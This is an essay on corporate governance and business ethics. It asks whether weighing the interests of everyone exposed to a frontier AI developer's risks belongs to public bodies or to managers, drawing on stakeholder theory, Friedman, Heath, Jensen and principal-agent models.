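# When a company's risks fall on everyone: is weighing the interests a task for the state or for managers?

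## The question and the ideas it rests on

Business ethicists have argued for decades over whose interests a company's managers should serve. Rauterberg (2016), in *The Corporation's Place in Society*, describes two camps that have little to do with each other. Most economists and corporate lawyers hold that a company should maximise value for its shareholders within the limits of the law. The leading view among business ethicists is stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should balance the interests of everyone the company affects, including employees, suppliers, customers, owners and the wider society. To do this, managers must decide how much weight each interest gets when they conflict. Critics such as the philosopher Joseph Heath and the economist Michael Jensen reply that much of this weighing is a public matter for legislatures and regulators to settle. The question is harder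 for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, because the risks they create may fall on everyone.

A company's risks ordinarily fall on a limited group of people. If a factory discharges waste into a river, an official could identify most of the people it harms, such as households that drink the water, farmers who irrigate with it, and people who fish downstream. There may be many of them, and some of the harm may appear only after years, but they can meet, choose someone to represent them, and sue or bargain. Usually they also vote in the country where the factory is located.

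Nobody could draw up such a list for a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of its models helped a terrorist design a pathogen, the dead could include people who had never used the model or heard of the company, and who lived where it sells nothing. "Universal exposure" here means that a company's activity puts everyone at some risk, whether or not they deal with the company. Carbon emissions also reach everyone, and a review for the British government that Rauterberg quotes called climate change the widest-ranging market failure ever seen. But climate damage comes from countless emitters together, whereas only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, and a single model might be enough to endanger everyone.

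The developers describe their risks in much the same way, because of what the models could do and how easily the effects would spread. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the developer Anthropic, writes of biological weapons that could threaten millions and of autonomous misbehaviour that might in extreme cases threaten humanity. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for its competitor OpenAI that models and expertise move globally, so a failure could do damage far beyond the country where it began. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts developing and storing a model among the possible sources of such harm, so a model that nobody has bought may already expose people.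 These statements do not measure the risk, and a company may also have commercial reasons to present its product as momentous. But having said these things in public, it can hardly object when others start from the premise that everyone is exposed.

### Stakeholders, fiduciaries and agents

The word "stakeholder" goes back to a 1963 memorandum of the Stanford Research Institute, which applied it to the groups without whose support an organisation would cease to exist. It listed shareowners, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and "society". In *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, Freeman and Reed (1983) thought that categories as broad as "society" could give managers only background, and offered two definitions. In the narrow sense, a stakeholder is any identifiable group or individual on which the organisation depends for its continued survival, such as a car maker's only supplier of brakes.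 In the wide sense, it is any identifiable group or individual who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of the organisation's objectives. This includes a protest group at the car maker's gates, even though the firm does not depend on it to survive.

Freeman and Reed preferred the wide sense for a strategic reason. Many executives resisted the idea that hostile groups had a stake in the company, but a strategy that leaves those groups out will miss people who can wreck it. This reasoning doesn't oblige a manager to act as an impartial judge among all the parties. Both of their lists include government agencies as another set of parties the company has to deal with. They also favoured better conduct by directors over structural change through legislation. Heath and Jensen instead treat government as the body that sets the terms on which everyone else deals.

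The word "identifiable" is hard to apply when a company's risks fall on everyone. Humanity can be identified as a group, but only in the way "society" can, and Freeman and Reed had found "society" too general to be useful. Other formulations by Freeman leave the word out, and the wide sense of "stakeholder" is commonly shortened to anyone who can affect the firm or whom the firm affects. Under that definition, everyone in the world is a stakeholder in such a company.

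A fiduciary duty is a duty to act loyally for a particular party. A trustee who invests an orphan's inheritance, for instance, must choose the investments that are best for the child, even if others would earn the trustee a commission. Freeman and Reed report the traditional view that managers owe a similar duty to stockholders. The moral form of stakeholder theory extends this duty to other groups. Heath (2006), in *Business Ethics without Stakeholders*, describes the theory as a set of fiduciary obligations that managers must somehow reconcile when the groups' interests conflict. Heath doubts that this is the most fruitful way to think about right and wrong in business.

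Loyalty is also hard to check. When people cannot fully observe what someone acting for them does, it is difficult to get that person to serve their interests. This is called the agency problem. Shareholders who read only the annual accounts, for example, cannot easily tell whether a chief executive bought a rival firm to raise profits or for the pleasure of running a bigger company. As Rauterberg points out, managers' natural goal is to enrich themselves, and legal scholars widely regard the gap between that goal and the owners' interests as the main problem for corporate law. A manager who faithfully pursues shareholder value is working for somebody else, which people who complain that shareholder value glorifies selfishness tend to miss.

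### Externalities, efficiency and the pace of rules

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it, such as when a factory's waste kills fish that other people depend on. Rauterberg traces the problem to rights that are hard to enforce. A landowner can keep trespassers off a field fairly easily, but can do little to protect the air above the house. The factory therefore leaves the damage out of its prices.

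A market failure occurs when competition does not lead to an efficient outcome. Externalities are one cause, and unequal information is another, as when a seller knows that a used car has bad brakes and the buyer does not. These cases matter because the usual defence of profit-seeking is that competition makes it benefit everyone. In a 1973 article that Heath cites, the economist Kenneth Arrow denied that this defence holds where firms pollute or know more than their customers.

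In these discussions, an outcome is called efficient, or Pareto efficient, when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. If two nurses each hold the shift the other would prefer, the arrangement is inefficient because swapping would make both better off.

The river example shows how the two ideas connect. Suppose the factory saves 10,000 dollars a year by leaving its waste untreated, and the people who fish downstream lose 30,000. If they paid the factory 15,000 a year to treat the waste, the factory would be 5,000 better off and they would be 15,000 better off, so the polluted river is not Pareto efficient. Whether anybody should have to pay a polluter to stop is a question of justice, which the Pareto criterion does not address. A few dozen people could conceivably make that deal, but several billion cannot make one with an AI developer, and it is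 hard to see how any of them would put a price on a small share in an unknown chance of catastrophe.

Strict Pareto improvements are also rare in politics. Even a law against fraud, in Rauterberg's example, makes con artists worse off. Economists therefore often use a weaker test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid. Nearly any rule for AI will also leave some people worse off, such as investors or patients who wait longer for a drug, so a regulator cannot rely on strict efficiency and must decide whose loss to accept.

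Rules also take time to make and enforce. Regulatory lag is the time between when a risk appears and when a rule that addresses it is enforced. If a new solvent began to poison a river and inspectors could first fine the factory six years later, the lag would be six years. Amodei compares the several years that the United States Congress can take to act with the four years in which AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He also concedes that acting too quickly has drawbacks. The Collingridge dilemma is the observation that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A legislature that acts before the danger is clear may burden companies with rules that don't address it.

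### The argument in six steps

With these terms, the case for leaving the balancing to public bodies runs as follows.

1. The activity of a frontier AI developer puts everyone at some risk.
2. Everyone is therefore a stakeholder of the company in the wide sense.
3. Whoever balances the interests of everyone needs a public mandate to do so and must be accountable to the public for the result.
4. Managers have neither the mandate nor the accountability.
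5. Public bodies have both.
6. The balancing therefore belongs to public regulation, and companies pursue their own aims within the rules.

This is a reconstruction, and neither Heath nor Jensen puts it exactly this way. Jensen mainly objects that a manager with several conflicting objectives has no basis for choosing between them. Heath would qualify the last clause of the reconstruction, because he thinks a company must not profit from a market failure even where the law permits it.

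Whether everyone is at risk is an empirical question. The evidence includes tests of what the models can do, the record of accidents, and the judgement of experts who do not work for the developers. If the serious harms turned out to fall only on paying customers, the developer, like the factory, could list the people it puts at risk.

Whether people exposed to a company's risks count as its stakeholders is mostly a matter of definition. The one substantive question is whether a risk affects the person who bears it even if the harm never happens. Most people would probably say that a leaking gas tank affects the family living beside it, even if the tank never explodes.

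The demand for a mandate is a claim in political philosophy that no experiment could settle. Someone could reject it, for example, by arguing that a wise and careful manager needs nobody's permission to take other people's interests into account.

Company law supplies most of the evidence on whether managers have a mandate, because it determines who appoints them, who can dismiss them, and to whom they owe their duties. Ordinary companies fit the argument well because their managers ultimately answer to shareholders. The public benefit corporation is a harder case. Its directors have a legal duty to balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company materially affects, and whether this duty amounts to a mandate from the public is open to dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not appear to claim such a mandate. *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*,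 in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he told leaders at the 2026 G7 summit, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that he told the Council in September 2026 that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people must shape them.

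The argument can still break down in practice, because showing that managers lack a mandate does not show that anyone else has a sufficient one. A legislature answers to the voters of one country. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same Security Council meeting that the threat crossed borders and that no member could contain it alone. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, understood the executives to be saying that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and agreed. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. His position leaves room for national rules, but rules made in Washington would still determine how much risk people in Lagos or Jakarta bear. The evidence on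 this step concerns whom public bodies represent, whom they can bind, and who can remove them.

The conclusion can also fail where a public body has the standing to act, because that body may be slow, captive to an interest group, or poorly informed. Rauterberg observes that even responsive democratic governments often fail to pass desirable laws, and that detecting and punishing every kind of wrongdoing would be extremely costly and intrusive. Amodei grants the old objection that regulators often lack the information they need to make complicated trade-offs. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". If that is accurate, the companies were pursuing their own aims while many of the rules that step 6 relies on did not yet exist. The relevant evidence is the history of when binding rules arrived, what companies did before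 then, and how firms performed when somebody asked their managers to serve several interests at once.

If no public body can represent everyone exposed to a company's risks, the company may have no legitimate body to refer the decision to. If one can but has not yet made a rule, the company at least knows whose decision it is waiting for, and has to work out what it owes outsiders in the meantime.

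## The philosophical case for leaving the balancing to public bodies

Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the dispute over whose interests managers should serve to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd argued the two sides in the *Harvard Law Review*. The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument for keeping managers out of public questions in a short essay for the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970. Its headline was "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", a wording that, as Elrick and Thies point out, appears only once in his writings. A good part of the essay, though, is about democracy and who may spend other people's money on public aims.

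### A tax that nobody voted for

Friedman starts from the executive's position as an employee of the shareholders. Suppose the executive cuts pollution by more than the law requires and by more than is good for the company. Shareholders pay for this if profits fall, customers if prices rise, and employees if wages fall. Each of them could have spent the money on a cause of their own choosing. The executive has in effect taxed them and decided how to spend the proceeds. In a democracy, taxing and spending are jobs for government, and elections, legislatures and courts exist to control the people who do them. Friedman thought that if executives did the same work, citizens should choose them in the same way.

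He also considered the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get by other means what they could not get by voting. This fairly describes some corporate campaigns, but it fits less well when a legislature has not yet looked at a problem, or when the people in danger live abroad and have no vote.

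The tax comparison fits gifts better than it fits spending to avoid endangering others. If an AI developer gives ten million dollars to an opera house, its shareholders pay for music they may not like, and Friedman's complaint seems right. Now suppose it spends the ten million on testing whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, which no law requires. The shareholders lose the same amount, but without the test, strangers would have carried a risk so that the shareholders could keep the money. If spending people's money without a vote is a tax, exposing people to danger without a vote looks at least as much like one. Friedman treated voluntary pollution control the same way as the opera gift, which required him to assume that the company was entitled to pollute in the first place.

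Packard, Mendenhall and Terjesen (2025), in *When is CSR Theft*, go further than Friedman. They call corporate social responsibility a theft from some of the firm's stakeholders, because it uses their resources for moral causes that not all of them support. They object to "non-profit-seeking moral activism", a description that fits the opera house well but fits the pathogen test only if the shareholders had a right to whatever the company saves by endangering other people.

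Friedman wrote in 1962 that a business must stay within the rules of the game, meaning "open and free competition without deception or fraud" (quoted in Elrick and Thies). In his 1970 essay he mentions ethical custom as well as law, but says little about which customs count. A company can compete openly and honestly while putting strangers in danger, so on Friedman's view legislation has to provide most of their protection.

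### Duties without loyalty

A manager may accept all this and still think that the company owes something to the people it endangers. Goodpaster (1991), in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis*, tried to work out what kind of duty this could be. He separates stakeholder analysis, which is finding out whom a decision affects and how, from stakeholder synthesis, which is turning that information into a decision. A chemical company that learns one of its tanks is leaking may find through analysis that forty households draw water nearby, but it still has to decide how much those households matter.

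A company that reasons strategically cares about the households only as far as they can help or hurt it, for example by suing. Goodpaster quotes Freeman as saying that managers will in practice have to leave out groups that currently have little power to affect the company. Goodpaster writes that this approach appears to yield business without ethics. What he calls the multi-fiduciary approach, in which managers owe the households the same kind of loyalty they owe shareholders, appears to yield ethics without business. If directors owed loyalty to everyone their company affects, the company would become a public institution. Its investors would have put their savings into something like a small government, in which they were one constituency among many.

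Goodpaster called this difficulty the stakeholder paradox. It seems essential for managers to consider outsiders for more than strategic reasons, yet somehow illegitimate for them to become everybody's fiduciary. He argued that managers owe outsiders the ordinary duties not to injure or deceive people, but not a duty of loyalty. Shareholders have those ordinary duties too, so they cannot authorise managers to do on their behalf what they have no right to do themselves. On this view, the chemical company must mend the tank, but it does not have to give the households a seat on its board.

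Freeman (1994), in *The Politics of Stakeholder Theory*, agrees with the philosopher John Boatright that there is no paradox. He attributes the appearance of one to the "separation thesis", the assumption that people can discuss business and ethics separately. A different objection concerns why managers owe loyalty to shareholders. If the reason is public policy, because lawmakers judged that companies work better that way, then lawmakers could extend the loyalty to other groups if that worked better still. This is a good objection to the idea that shareholders have a natural claim on managers, but it doesn't weaken the case for public bodies, because it makes the legislature the source of managers' duties.

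### Heath's argument

In *Business Ethics without Stakeholders*, Heath builds on Goodpaster's distinction and finds problems with both of the usual definitions of a stakeholder.

In the narrow sense, stakeholders are the groups on which a company depends. Heath's example is a General Motors plant that moves from Detroit to Mexico. The workers in Detroit are employees, they have a union, and their city has a government that can speak up for them. The Mexicans who would get the jobs are not employees yet, and may not know that the company is thinking of hiring them. They may be poorer than the workers in Detroit and have more to gain. A manager who looks only at the groups the company already depends on will leave them out. Heath has a related objection to Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood's 1997 proposal to classify stakeholders by how salient they are to managers. They remark that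 a group that is good at building coalitions can move itself into the top category. Heath grants that the classification may be useful in strategy, but says that as a foundation for ethics it tends to favour the groups that complain the loudest.

The narrow definition would leave out many people at risk from an AI model. A developer depends on its engineers, investors, customers and chip makers, but not on a farmer in Bolivia who has never used a computer.

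The wide definition of a stakeholder includes the farmer and the rest of humanity, making everyone "a stakeholder in everything". Some writers also include the environment, which a textbook cited by Heath introduces as "the silent stakeholder". Besides the length of the list, Heath objects to treating managers as fiduciaries for everyone on it, because a fiduciary has to take someone's side. A trustee who considered the orphan's interests and the stockbroker's with equal sympathy would be a bad trustee. A manager who owes loyalty to everyone cannot take anyone's side, so the phrase "a fiduciary for all" contradicts itself.

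This argument needs a slight qualification. One trustee can serve three sisters, and has to be fair among them while taking their side against outsiders. The duty is one of loyalty because there are outsiders. A fiduciary for all of humanity would have none, but could still keep one part of the duty, which is not to use the position for private gain. However, someone who must be fair to everybody and must not profit from the job is in much the same position as a judge or a public official. That supports Heath's next step, which is that impartial weighing belongs to democratic deliberation.

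On this view, public bodies should weigh the interests because doing so involves disagreements that expertise cannot settle. Suppose a new model would bring a cancer drug forward by two years but slightly raise the chance of an engineered epidemic. Specialists can estimate both effects, but reasonable people will still disagree about how much risk the drug is worth. A democracy gives them a way to argue about it, reach a decision that binds those who lose, and remove the people who decided badly. A manager who consulted widely and thought hard might reach a better answer, but those who disagreed would have no particular reason to accept it. Legislatures also give more attention to those who press their interests hardest. Industries lobby them, and the Mexicans in Heath's example have neither a vote in Michigan nor a seat on the board of General Motors. The advantage of a legislature is that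 some of the people it neglects can vote against it.

Heath illustrates the neglect of diffuse harms with inflation. If a car maker ends a strike by raising wages ten per cent and adds the cost to its prices, the workers are better off, the shareholders keep their margin, and each customer pays a little more. If steelmakers and railways do the same, prices rise everywhere and people on fixed pensions lose a good part of their real income. They took no part in the wage talks, and they have no single company to protest against. A manager who balanced the interests of every organised group would still have missed them. As Heath tells it, only governments attended to the problem. Friedman had argued that an executive who holds prices down to fight inflation cannot tell whether this slows it or merely leaves customers with more money to spend on something else.

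AI risk, like inflation, is spread thinly across many people. If a model gave each person alive a one-in-a-million chance of dying, hardly anybody would have reason to organise against it, yet the expected toll among eight billion people would be 8,000 deaths. Customers and employees do bargain with a developer, but they have reasons to focus on other things. Customers want a more capable model, and employees may own shares.

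The comparison with inflation fails in two respects. Many firms produce inflation together, so one that held its prices steady would hardly slow it, whereas a developer can sometimes remove a particular danger by not releasing a particular model. Voters also notice inflation every week in the shops and will soon complain if the government ignores it, but a small chance of catastrophe may go unnoticed until the catastrophe happens. The inflation example therefore gives good reason to expect companies to overlook the danger, but much weaker reason to expect governments to notice it.

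### The attorney and the judge

Heath explains why it is morally acceptable for managers not to weigh everyone's interests by appealing to the division of moral labour, in which different institutional roles carry different responsibilities and no single role answers for everything. He compares the manager with a defence attorney, who may do her best for a client she believes to be guilty. People would think badly of her if she held back in court because she felt sorry for the victim. She can be partial because a prosecutor argues the other side, a judge holds both of them to the rules, and often a jury decides, which makes the trial as a whole reasonably fair. A manager can likewise work for the shareholders while competitors, customers and regulators carry out their own roles.

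An attorney who takes on a client still has the duties she had before. Brennan, in *Joseph Heath, Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of Heath's 2014 book of essays, points out that his lawyer may not dump toxins in the ocean to keep him out of jail. Brennan uses baseball to explain how taking sides can serve a common purpose. People stage a game to have fun, but the players try to win rather than to maximise the fun, which results from good rules.

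The comparison depends on there being a judge. Without one, there is no fair procedure to justify a lawyer who conceals the weak points of her case, and she is helping one person at the expense of others. A manager's partiality is equally hard to justify where no regulator can refuse permission. Somebody must also argue the opposing case, and nobody outside a developer can do this if only the developer knows what its model did in testing. The judge must also be independent. Brennan describes how companies and other interest groups lobby to control the rules for their own benefit, which economists call rent seeking. He doubts that Heath has told a firm what to do when its competitors already cheat in this way with the regulator's help.

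Heath partly answers the problem of the missing judge, since his market failures approach rules out some profits that the law allows. But a manager who follows it has to work out what an absent regulator would have forbidden, and so does some of the weighing that Heath took away from managers.

### From one firm to a whole industry

*Stakeholder Theory, Corporate Governance and Public Management* (2004), by Heath and the philosopher Wayne Norman, gives a further reason for preferring legislation. Moral reasons apply generally, so if a paint company ought to give up a solvent because it damages people's lungs, every company that uses the solvent in the same way ought to give it up too. A duty that is sound for a whole industry is a good candidate for a law. A law would bind careless firms as well as conscientious ones, so the careless could not undercut the rest. Anyone who finds a convincing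 new duty for managers should therefore propose it to the legislature.

The converse is a problem for the view that companies should go beyond the law. If there is good reason not to impose a duty on every paint company, it is hard to see why one of them should take it on. If officials have studied the solvent and found that all the substitutes are worse, a company that switches to one anyway makes things worse on its own authority.

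That example works because the officials rejected the duty on its merits. Officials might also decline to make a law because it would cost too much to enforce or because nobody can write it clearly. Undertakers should not exploit their customers' grief, but few people would want an inspector in every funeral parlour. In such cases a company may have the duty even though the law would be bad. And where no legislature has considered a question, a manager can't infer anything about the merits from the absence of a law.

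A rule that would be wise for an industry can be unwise for one firm to follow alone. If every frontier developer paused for six months to test its models, the world might be safer, but if only one did, its customers and researchers might go to a less careful rival, and the risk might not fall at all. A manager therefore has a strong reason to support a law requiring the pause and a weaker reason to pause without one. The strength of that second reason depends on how much danger the company's own model adds. If that model could cause a catastrophe by itself, a rival's recklessness does little to justify releasing it.

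### How stakeholder theorists reply

Stakeholder theorists often answer that they do not hold the theory their critics attack. In *What Stakeholder Theory is Not*, Phillips, Freeman and Wicks (2003) reject as a misinterpretation the idea that managers must treat all stakeholders equally. In their view, a company can owe more to those who contribute more. This answers the charge that stakeholder theory requires managers to divide profits equally. It is a less complete reply to Goodpaster and Heath, because Freeman himself had earlier used fiduciary language, writing with William Evan that management must act in the interests of the stakeholders as their agent.

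Phillips's *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics* (2003) defines more exactly who counts as a stakeholder. It adapts a principle of fair play from the political philosopher John Rawls, under which a group that accepts the benefits of a joint effort owes something to the others who cooperate in it. The organisation's own norms determine what the group owes, and those norms are tested by whether they survive discussion among all the parties. A company has accepted no such benefits from protesters at its gates. If they can seriously help or harm the company or its stakeholders, Phillips calls them "derivative" stakeholders, and a manager should pay attention to them but owes them no duties of fairness. Other people are not stakeholders, and Phillips considers this last category vital because "if everyone is a stakeholder, then the term is empty and adds no value."

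On this account, the Bolivian farmer is not a stakeholder of an AI developer, however much danger she is in, because the developer has accepted nothing from her. A blogger whose writing the developer used to train its model might have a better claim, but Phillips looks for voluntary contributions, and the blogger's complaint would probably be about payment rather than safety. Phillips still thinks there are limits on what the company may do to the farmer, because he says that a vast array of moral duties exists apart from stakeholder obligations. He treats the natural environment the same way, saying that a company may have a duty not to harm it unnecessarily even though it is not a stakeholder. This is close to Goodpaster's position. It also removes a step from the argument for public bodies as the previous section reconstructed it, because Phillips would deny that being at risk makes people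 stakeholders. He therefore does not need managers to balance the interests of humanity, or a mandate for them to do so.

Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, reply more practically that every manager makes trade-offs, including one who works only for shareholders. She has to find terms on which employees and suppliers will give their best, and there is no formula for predicting how a new plant in Indonesia will affect operations in Paris. Managers need judgement under any theory, so conflicts between groups are not a particular problem for stakeholder theory. The three also describe business as voluntary, so the interests of the various groups must roughly align, because a group that does badly will leave.

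They are right that managers already make trade-offs. A developer that releases a model in May when it could have kept testing until September has traded safety against revenue, even if no one there described it that way. Heath cannot expect managers never to affect the balance. But that managers make these decisions does not show that they may set the terms themselves. The trade-offs in this reply are also mostly among people who can leave. An engineer who dislikes the terms can find another job, but the farmer has nowhere to go that an engineered pathogen would not reach.

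For this reason the two sides disagree most sharply about politics. Freeman and colleagues want managers to settle conflicts well enough that stakeholders neither leave nor use the political process to regulate the company. They write that creating value for stakeholders is important, if only to avoid "the folly of regulation and government expropriation." That may be sensible advice for dealing with a supplier who wants better terms, but people who have no contract with the company and no way to leave may be able to bargain only through politics.

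The same article raises an objection to the division of moral labour itself. A manager who believes that her only responsibility is to make money for shareholders will find it easier to excuse harm to everyone else. The article calls this moral myopia and mentions the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth. In a note to *Business Ethics without Stakeholders*, Heath gives almost the opposite reading of Enron, in which its managers failed to maximise profits and then kept more than 26 billion dollars of debt off the balance sheet to create an illusion of profitability, while enriching themselves. The case fits his reading better, since Enron's shareholders were among the victims. The general worry remains, however, that people whose role excuses them from thinking about strangers may be slow to notice when nobody else is thinking about those strangers either.

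Brennan has less patience with these replies. He quotes a 2010 book in which Freeman and his co-authors say that, under the theory, managers are to "pay attention" to the interests they affect, and count even the shareholder view as an instance of it. Brennan remarks that such a theory can have no counterexamples because it has no content. His criticism is unfair to Phillips, whose principle excludes a great many people, but it has some force against the looser formula. Managers who are to weigh everyone's interests need the authority to set the weights. Paying attention requires no such authority, but managers still have to decide about the cancer drug and the epidemic, and the formula doesn't help them do so.

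### What changes when everyone is exposed

A manager cannot be partial to the whole of humanity, so when a company's risks fall on everyone, its duties to them cannot be called fiduciary. This matters less than Heath's argument may suggest, because Goodpaster had already shown that a company can have duties to outsiders without being their fiduciary, and Phillips agrees. An AI developer's correct claim that it cannot be a trustee for humanity therefore does not explain why it may release a model.

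It is less obvious that universal exposure strengthens the claim that managers lack a mandate. The number of people exposed does not strengthen it by itself, since the managers of a factory that poisons 300 people have no more right to decide how much poison is acceptable than if it poisoned everybody. But 300 people, like the households on the river, have other remedies, and they can refuse their consent. Consent matters because Freeman and colleagues accept, in their restatement of the shareholder view, that nobody may use property to harm others, at least without their permission. Eight billion people cannot each give or withhold permission. One could conclude that nobody may impose a risk on everyone, but a similar rule for smaller risks would end driving and aviation, and few people would accept it. Without such a ban, some institution has to give or refuse permission on everyone's behalf.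 A premise that stakeholder theorists themselves accept thus leads to something like a public authority. This argument is better than the one about loyalty, and it holds whether or not the people at risk count as stakeholders.

The case for leaving the balancing to public bodies does not entitle managers to ignore outsiders in the meantime. An attorney can favor a client because a judge hears both sides, and managers at a frontier AI developer would need a similar judge who can rule on a risk to everybody. A regulator that answers to one country's voters fills that role for only some of the people at risk. Where no regulator has ruled, a company that releases its model has decided for itself how much risk other people should bear, and it cannot claim to have left that decision to the public.

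## What economic models say about firms with more than one objective

A developer that releases a model before any regulator has ruled on it must weigh its own gains against a danger to strangers. Economists have studied whether a manager with several aims can choose between them consistently, and whether her choices would leave people better off than profit-seeking would. Michael Jensen is best known for defending profit on both questions, though only one of his two main claims is about profit.

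### Jensen's two claims

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), Jensen considers a company whose managers want to increase both this year's profit and market share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a price of $60 the company earns $90 million and holds 20 per cent of the market. At $50 it earns $100 million and holds 30 per cent, and at $40 it earns $70 million and holds 45 per cent. Cutting the price from $60 to $50 improves both figures, so the decision is easy. Cutting it again to $40 adds 15 points of market share but reduces profit by $30 million, and managers instructed to maximise both cannot work out from that instruction whether to make the cut.

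The single-objective argument starts from a mathematical difficulty. The choice that maximises one quantity will usually not maximise another, unless the two always rise and fall together. Jensen concludes that a manager who must maximise both has in effect no objective. Nobody can judge her afterwards either, because she can point to whichever figure went up.

Jensen proposes combining the quantities into one, V = f(x, y, ...), where x might be profit, y market share, and the other variables anything else that matters. The function f determines how much of one quantity makes up for a loss of another. If each point of market share counts as much as $1 million of profit, V is 110, 130 and 115 at the three prices, and the managers should charge $50. If each point counts as much as $3 million, V is 150, 190 and 205, and they should charge $40.

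The argument so far doesn't require V to be profit. A company could include its workers' wages or the lives of strangers, provided somebody had decided how much each counted. The argument applies only against theories that list interests without weighing them. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) similarly argues that stakeholder theory is radically indeterminate until it borrows premises from welfare economics, moral philosophy or political theory. *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics* argues for using welfare economics, and points out that directors who work for shareholders have long had methods for trading money now against money later. The choice among these sources matters because welfare economics starts from people's own preferences and often measures them by what people would pay. By that measure, a poor farmer's safety counts for less because she can pay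 little for it, whereas many moral theories would count her life equally with anyone else's.

Freeman and colleagues reply that managers need judgement under any theory, but this answers only part of Jensen's argument. A manager with good judgement may well weigh interests consistently without writing the weights down. People outside the company still cannot tell whether she chose as she was supposed to.

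Jensen also claims that V should be the total market value of the firm, meaning its shares, its debt and any other financial claims on it. If a company buys from willing sellers, sells to willing buyers and has money left over, it has probably made something worth more than what it used up. Jensen therefore thinks society does best when every company maximises its value, provided there are no externalities or monopolies and every good has a price. He leaves externalities and monopoly to government, which sets the rules. He predicts that companies that try to solve these problems voluntarily will lose out to less public-spirited rivals, or survive only by spending profits they earn from a protected position.

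Jones and Felps (2013), in *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare*, dispute this on utilitarian grounds. They argue that making money for owners may once have been a suitable aim for companies but no longer is. Jensen's own condition is not met when a company's product endangers everyone, so the dispute need not be settled in that case. Until a government has dealt with the externality, his argument gives no reason to think that maximising the developer's value benefits society. It still gives managers a reason to have a consistent V.

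### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Someone also has to make sure that managers pursue V. *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) quotes Jensen's worry that stakeholder theory lets managers spend the firm's resources on "their own favorite causes", such as art or medical research. An agreed formula would prevent this if the owners could measure everything in it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when they can measure only some of it.

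In a simple version of their model, an employee divides her effort between two tasks. Her employer cannot observe the effort. The results of one task are visible, though partly a matter of luck, and the other task leaves nothing to measure. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus, α, for each unit of the visible result. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, the bonus draws her away from the task that nobody can measure. The best bonus for the employer is

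α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes tiring, r is the employee's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in the visible result. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when luck matters more. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the employee gives up on the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one, so the numerator is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces.

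Suppose an hour spent preparing a launch is worth $10,000 to an AI developer, an hour of safety testing is worth $15,000, and each extra hour on the launch takes an hour from testing. Each hour moved to the launch then loses the company $5,000, so it would do better to pay a plain salary than to offer any bonus for launches. This works only if people on salary still do a reasonable amount of both tasks, which Holmström and Milgrom assume because some work is pleasant enough to do without extra pay.

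A board that tells managers to weigh profit against public safety but pays them according to revenue should therefore expect them to neglect safety. Jensen's choice of V has the same weakness, because a company's market value reflects harm to strangers only as far as investors expect the company to suffer for it. Holmström and Milgrom also find that an employer does better to give easily measured work to one person and hard-to-measure work to another, who can then be paid a salary. This gives some support to the division of moral labour, in which a company pursues profit and a salaried official looks after safety. But the official's work is also hard to judge, because if no catastrophe happens, she may have prevented one or there may never have been one coming.

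### An illustrative release decision

In a hypothetical example, a developer can release a model now or test it for several more months. Releasing now earns an extra $2 billion but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year's output of the world economy. The expected harm to outsiders is the chance multiplied by the harm, or $10 billion. Subtracting this from the company's gain leaves a net loss of $8 billion, so on this measure the developer should keep testing.

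Release is in the developer's own financial interest. If it has $500 billion in assets, it can pay no more than that in damages, however large the harm. Its expected liability is therefore a ten-thousandth of $500 billion, or $50 million, which is far less than the $2 billion.

| Added chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to outsiders | Developer's expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | $400 billion | $2 billion |
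| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $50 million |
| 1 in 50,000 | $2 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 million | $500,000 |

The release breaks even at a 1 in 50,000 chance of harm if the harm to everyone is counted, and at 1 in 250 if the developer considers only its own money. Between those two chances, the developer gains by releasing and the world as a whole loses.

Two honest people could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, since there is no record of past catastrophes of this kind to estimate it from. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm falls to $1 billion and release is the better choice under V. A manager who wants to release can therefore choose the more optimistic estimate without disputing the formula.

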